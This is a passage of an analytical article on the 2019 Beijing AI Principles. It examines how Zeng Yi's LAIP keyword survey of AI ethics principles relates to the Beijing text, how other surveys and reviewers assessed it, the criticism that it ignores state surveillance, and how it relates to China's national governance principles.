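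Zeng's earlier convictions better explain why harmony appears in the Beijing text. He had already written HAIP when the LAIP paper appeared. Other Chinese sources also invoked harmony. Heath notes that a national textbook on engineering ethics lists "harmony precedes conflict" among four Chinese characteristics, and the national principles of June 2019 referred to "human-machine harmony". But the phrase "optimizing symbiosis" and its application to AI point to Zeng in particular.

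The main evidence that the comparison shaped the Beijing text is its "Long-term Planning" principle and its breadth. Zeng and Lu had counted proposals and found that few issuers planned for AGI, which gave them a reason to include such planning even if they already thought it important. The Beijing text also mentions all ten LAIP topics, if "accountable" counts as a form of "accountability", which only one of the 27 earlier proposals did. Such breadth would be expected from drafters who had criticized other sets of principles as incomplete, but a text with 15 principles on varied subjects could also cover ten broad topics unintentionally.

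The partial match on harmony is evidence against the drafters having used the recommendations as a checklist. The comparison more likely helped by making two of the drafters unusually familiar with other people's principles. This influence is hard to distinguish from the use of content common to many sets of principles, because a survey is one way people learn what is common.

Neither Zeng nor BAAI appears to have said, at least in English, that the drafters used LAIP. Zeng and colleagues described the platform on their center's website in April 2019 without mentioning a new set of principles. Zeng's 2020 slides cover both projects and include a page headed "What we can learn from this landscape", but none of the lessons on it concerns the drafting of the Beijing text. Chinese accounts of the drafting may contain more detail. According to a photo caption on the International Research Center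 for AI Ethics and Governance page, Zeng introduced the "design and details" of the principles at the release, so a recording or transcript of that talk would be worth checking.

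## Where the Beijing principles stand among other sets

In November 2020 Zeng told a forum of the German Ethics Council, which advises the German government and parliament, that none of the at least 76 proposals LAIP had counted by then covered more than 70% of the "finer topics". Zeng also concluded that proposals should "complete each other" instead of competing.

The second lesson repeats the argument of the 2018 paper. The 70% figure supports it better than the 2018 scores did, since one of those was 100%. But the slide does not define the finer topics, and any document will look incomplete if its subject is divided finely enough.

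Zeng's slide of visions for AI lists the Beijing text under "AI for Sustainable Development", along with the science ministry's committee, the United Arab Emirates and an initiative called AI4Good. It puts Google and the consultancy PwC under "Responsible AI", the EU's expert group under "Trustworthy AI", and Stanford and Japan under human-centered AI. These headings look like the organizations' own slogans rather than results of LAIP's text analysis. The Beijing text calls for "the sustainable development of nature and society". It also says that developers should "Be Responsible", that systems should be "trustworthy" and that AI should "serve humanity", so Zeng could have put it under any of the other three headings.

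### The ten topics applied to the Beijing text

The LAIP paper predates the Beijing Principles, and Zeng's slides contain no separate score for them. The table below is a new calculation, not a LAIP result. It uses the 2018 scoring rule, which is simple enough to apply by hand, with the original hand-picked keywords and the English copy of the principles from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance.

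| Topic | Matching words | Where they appear |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity | humanity, human values, dignity, freedom, well-being, education | Do Good, For Humanity, Education and Training |
| Collaboration | cooperation | Harmony and Cooperation |
| Share | share, equal | Open and Share, Harmony and Cooperation |
| Fairness | discrimination, biases | Be Ethical |
| Transparency | transparency | Be Ethical |
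| Privacy | privacy, informed | For Humanity, Informed-consent |
| Security | security | Control Risks |
| Safety | safety, controllability | Control Risks |
| Accountability | none | – |
| AGI/ASI | AGI, superintelligence | Long-term Planning |

The Beijing text matches nine of the ten topics, or 90%. It misses accountability because the keywords for that topic are "accountability" and "responsibility", while the text has only "accountable" and "responsible". Zeng and colleagues' extended keywords, which add words with the same root, would almost certainly have included both. That would raise the score to 100%, level with the top proposal of 2018.

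This is compatible with Zeng's 70% figure because the two percentages use different lists. Suppose someone split each of the ten topics into three finer ones. A document that mentioned one finer topic from each group would still cover all ten original topics, but only 10 of the 30 finer ones, or 33%. For example, Asilomar's judicial transparency and failure transparency could be two finer topics, whereas the Beijing text asks only for "improving its transparency". If LAIP had added the Beijing text by October 2020, as seems likely, Zeng was putting his own document at 70% or less.

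The high score also depends on very little text. Fairness and transparency appear only in "Be Ethical", security and safety only in "Control Risks", and AGI only in "Long-term Planning". Removing those three of the 15 principles would reduce coverage from ten topics to five.

The amount of text the researcher extracts from a document matters even more. The Beijing titles alone, the kind of text LAIP mostly used, match four topics: humanity, collaboration, share and privacy. They match six if "Be Responsible" counts toward accountability and "Control Risks" toward safety. Depending on the extract, the same document could score from 40% to 100%, a wider range than the gap between first and fourteenth place in the 2018 ranking.

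### Independent surveys

In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) compared 21 guidelines, including the Beijing text. He usually left out documents that dealt with only one country, but he included this one because China's science ministry backed it and because he wanted texts from the three largest AI powers, the EU, the United States and China. In his table he calls it the "AI principles of China", which overstates its official standing. Its inclusion is evidence of China's importance more than of the text's own influence.

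Hagendorff's rule was stricter than LAIP's. He counted an issue only if a guideline discussed it explicitly in at least one paragraph, unless the guideline was so short that it consisted entirely of brief mentions. At 766 words, the Beijing text was the fifth shortest of the 21. He marked it as covering accountability, privacy and fairness, which nearly 80% of the guidelines covered. He also marked it as covering employment and public education about AI, which only eight guidelines covered. This supports the view that the text is broad for its length.

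The two methods produce different results on advanced AI. Hagendorff wrote that none of the guidelines discussed "the danger of a malevolent AGI or existential threats". The Beijing text calls for research on the "potential risks" of AGI and superintelligence, which counts as a match under LAIP's rule. But it does not describe those risks, so Hagendorff had some reason not to count the sentence as a discussion of them.

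The choice of categories also affects how the Beijing principles compare with other sets. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) compares ten reviews of AI principles. One is a 2020 survey by Fjeld and colleagues, which sorted 47 principles from 36 documents into eight themes: accountability, privacy, fairness, safety and security, transparency, human control of technology, professional responsibility, and human values. The Beijing text touches on nearly all of these, though human control is a weak match because the text mentions only "controllability" and human autonomy. None of the eight themes is about cooperation, sharing or AGI, so a reader who knew the Beijing text only through them would find it quite ordinary.

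### Outside assessments

Reviewers disagreed about how practical the Beijing text is. In her essay for Nesta, Danit Gal found it similar to existing international principles, but distinctive in its "detailed and action-oriented goals", its reference to optimizing symbiosis and its long-term outlook. MERICS also called its goals "action-oriented", but the wording is so close to Gal's that the two judgments may not be independent. TechNode thought the text lacked concrete steps for implementation.

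TechNode was more accurate. "Informed-consent" does call for a specific mechanism, a way to revoke data and services. But "Control Risks" sets no test that a system must pass, and "Subdivision and Implementation" leaves detailed guidelines for later. Hagendorff found no technical explanation of how to carry out the Beijing principles, but this was typical, since he found none in 18 of the other guidelines either.

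TechNode also judged that the Beijing text had more substance than the OECD's principles, which it described as ten single sentences. Hagendorff's table lists the OECD recommendation at 3,249 words, more than four times the length of the Beijing text, so TechNode was probably looking at a summary. TechNode was right that the Beijing text acknowledges the risks of AGI and superintelligence. Gal went too far in calling the long-term outlook unique, since at least one of the 27 earlier proposals in LAIP had mentioned AGI or superintelligence. The Beijing text's connection to Chinese philosophy is better evidence of its originality.

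The idea that reviewers found most distinctive in the Beijing text later met resistance abroad, at least in Zeng's wording. According to *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics* (Zhu, 2022), Zeng served on the expert group for UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and proposed "harmonious symbiosis" as one of its core values. Several Asian and African expert groups and government representatives approved, but others could not accept the terms "harmony" and "a community with a shared future for mankind". The text that all 193 member states adopted uses the phrase "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". It kept a related idea, that AI should not threaten the coexistence of humans, other living beings and the natural environment.

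#### State surveillance

The most serious criticism concerns surveillance in China at the time. TechNode thought the drafters had probably written in good faith, but found the principles hard to take seriously given the government's mass surveillance of certain ethnic groups. It cited a 2018 paper by publicly funded researchers on AI models that could identify a person's ethnicity. It also cited an Alibaba system with 1,100 facial recognition cameras in Shanghai. Alibaba was a member of the alliance that endorsed the principles.

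MERICS reported a similar gap between principles and practice, but argued that China's leaders see no contradiction because they regard security and stability as the highest collective goods, above personal privacy and individual rights. On this view, a government can promise to respect privacy and still collect data freely for policing. Critics of that practice can find little in the Beijing principles to cite against it. "For Humanity" calls for respect for privacy and freedom, but none of the 15 principles mentions the police or limits what the state may do.

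In his 2020 talk, Zeng criticized some uses of AI in China, including facial and emotion recognition in classrooms and delivery apps whose algorithms pushed riders to speed. These examples involve schools and companies, and his slides do not discuss ethnic profiling or surveillance by the security services. Counts of the topics in a set of principles do not reflect any of this, and the Beijing text would score the same on privacy whether or not anyone followed it.

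### The National Governance Principles

In October 2020, Zeng described the Beijing text to Jia as part of putting the National Governance Principles into practice. He said that Beijing, as the first pilot zone for AI, had been working on "technical groundings" of the national principles and had released the Beijing text through BAAI.

The dates do not fit this account well, because the Beijing principles came out 23 days before the national ones. The Beijing drafters could not have been applying a published document, though they may have known what the national principles would say, since Zeng sat on the committee. More likely, he was describing a role that the Beijing text acquired later. When the national principles appeared, *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019) quoted Zeng as saying that the pilot zones in Beijing and Shanghai would show "more concrete ways being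 implemented".

The two texts share a good deal, as an English translation, DigiChina's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*, shows:

| Subject | Beijing AI Principles | National Governance Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing data | Mechanisms to revoke data and services | Mechanisms to authorize and revoke the use of personal data |
| Monopolies | Avoid data and platform monopolies | Avoid data and platform monopolies |
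| Advanced AI | Research on the risks of augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence | Research on risks from "increasingly advanced AI" |
| Accountability | Make systems more accountable | A mechanism to clarify who is responsible, including developers and users |
| Employment | Caution about AI that could greatly affect jobs | No provision on jobs |

The Beijing text is more specific than the national principles on advanced AI and employment, but the national text goes further on accountability and on the illegal collection of personal data. This only partly fits the view that the Beijing text put the national principles into practice, since it should then be the more specific of the two. By the LAIP rule, counting different forms of the same word, the national principles cover nine of the ten topics. They do not cover AGI/ASI because they mention neither AGI nor superintelligence.

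Zhu found that the Beijing and national texts and the industry pledge of May 2019 all list five principles common around the world, as well as diversity and inclusivity, and openness and sharing. Overlapping groups appear to have written the Beijing and national texts in parallel. Zeng later presented the national text as a framework and the Beijing text as its local application.

### LAIP in later research

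Other researchers use LAIP as a reference, though some describe it inaccurately. Within weeks of the Beijing release, TechNode referred readers to it for a full list of AI principles. In 2025, Younas put its total at more than 100 frameworks. That would mean slower growth than in the first two years, when the collection nearly tripled, but the figure is too imprecise to show how much slower.

Younas's findings are not fully independent of LAIP. He identified ten recurring themes through an "interpretive reading" of LAIP's keyword scheme, without counting how often each appeared. Several of them, such as fairness, transparency, privacy, safety, accountability and collaboration, are LAIP topics. Younas and Zeng also both work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, though in different institutes.

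Papademas and colleagues used the 2018 paper to help decide which principles an assessment of trustworthy AI should include. Their text correctly says that Zeng and colleagues chose the keywords by hand, but their table lists all ten topics as "converging" principles, when they were only the categories that LAIP searched for. The mistake is clearest for AGI/ASI, since most of the 27 proposals mentioned neither. It probably did little harm, because Papademas and colleagues went on to use seven requirements from the EU's expert group, which do not include AGI.

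*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025), a doctoral dissertation that compares approaches to AI governance, makes a more basic error. It credits LAIP with finding eight common principles, including "professional responsibility" and "human control of technology". These are almost word for word the eight themes of Fjeld and colleagues' survey, and they do not match LAIP's ten topics, which include collaboration, share and AGI/ASI. Du cites a 2022 LAIP source, so the website may have displayed the eight themes by then, but Du more likely confused the two projects. The dissertation also misnames LAIP as the "Landscape of AI Principles".

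### One person as drafter and comparer

Zeng both wrote sets of principles and ran the project that compared them. This is not unusual. Papademas and colleagues describe a 2018 paper in which Floridi and colleagues reviewed six documents and reduced their 47 principles to five, one of which, explicability, they added themselves. That paper presented the comparison and the new principles together, whereas Zeng's comparison and the Beijing text came out separately, so a reader of one could easily miss his part in the other. TechNode mentioned both roles when it recommended LAIP.

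Little evidence suggests that Zeng used LAIP to promote his own documents. HAIP did not top either 2018 ranking, and he did not rank the Beijing principles above any other set in his 2020 slides.

The choice of topics is a bigger concern, because Zeng and Lu helped choose all ten in 2018 and then worked on a text that matches every one. Even if they never consulted the list while drafting, the same sense of what matters in AI ethics probably shaped both the list and the text. A high score for the Beijing text is therefore weak evidence that it is complete by anyone else's standards.

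The two roles are also hard to separate when Zeng speaks about other people's principles. He told Jia that the world needed a framework meaningful to different organizations, cultures and countries, and that the national principles represented "such a framework", though in 2018 he had argued against adopting any single set. He also said that the national principles put particular emphasis on sustainable development compared with others worldwide. He may be right, but none of LAIP's ten original topics covers sustainability, so the 2018 analysis could not have shown it. Someone who knew Zeng as the founder of LAIP might reasonably take the remark as a finding, but it was his opinion of a text he had helped write.

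Outside researchers could test some of these judgments by scoring the documents themselves. The 57 original keywords are public, but repeating the full 2018 analysis would also require the extracts from each proposal and the complete extended keyword lists, neither of which is in the paper.
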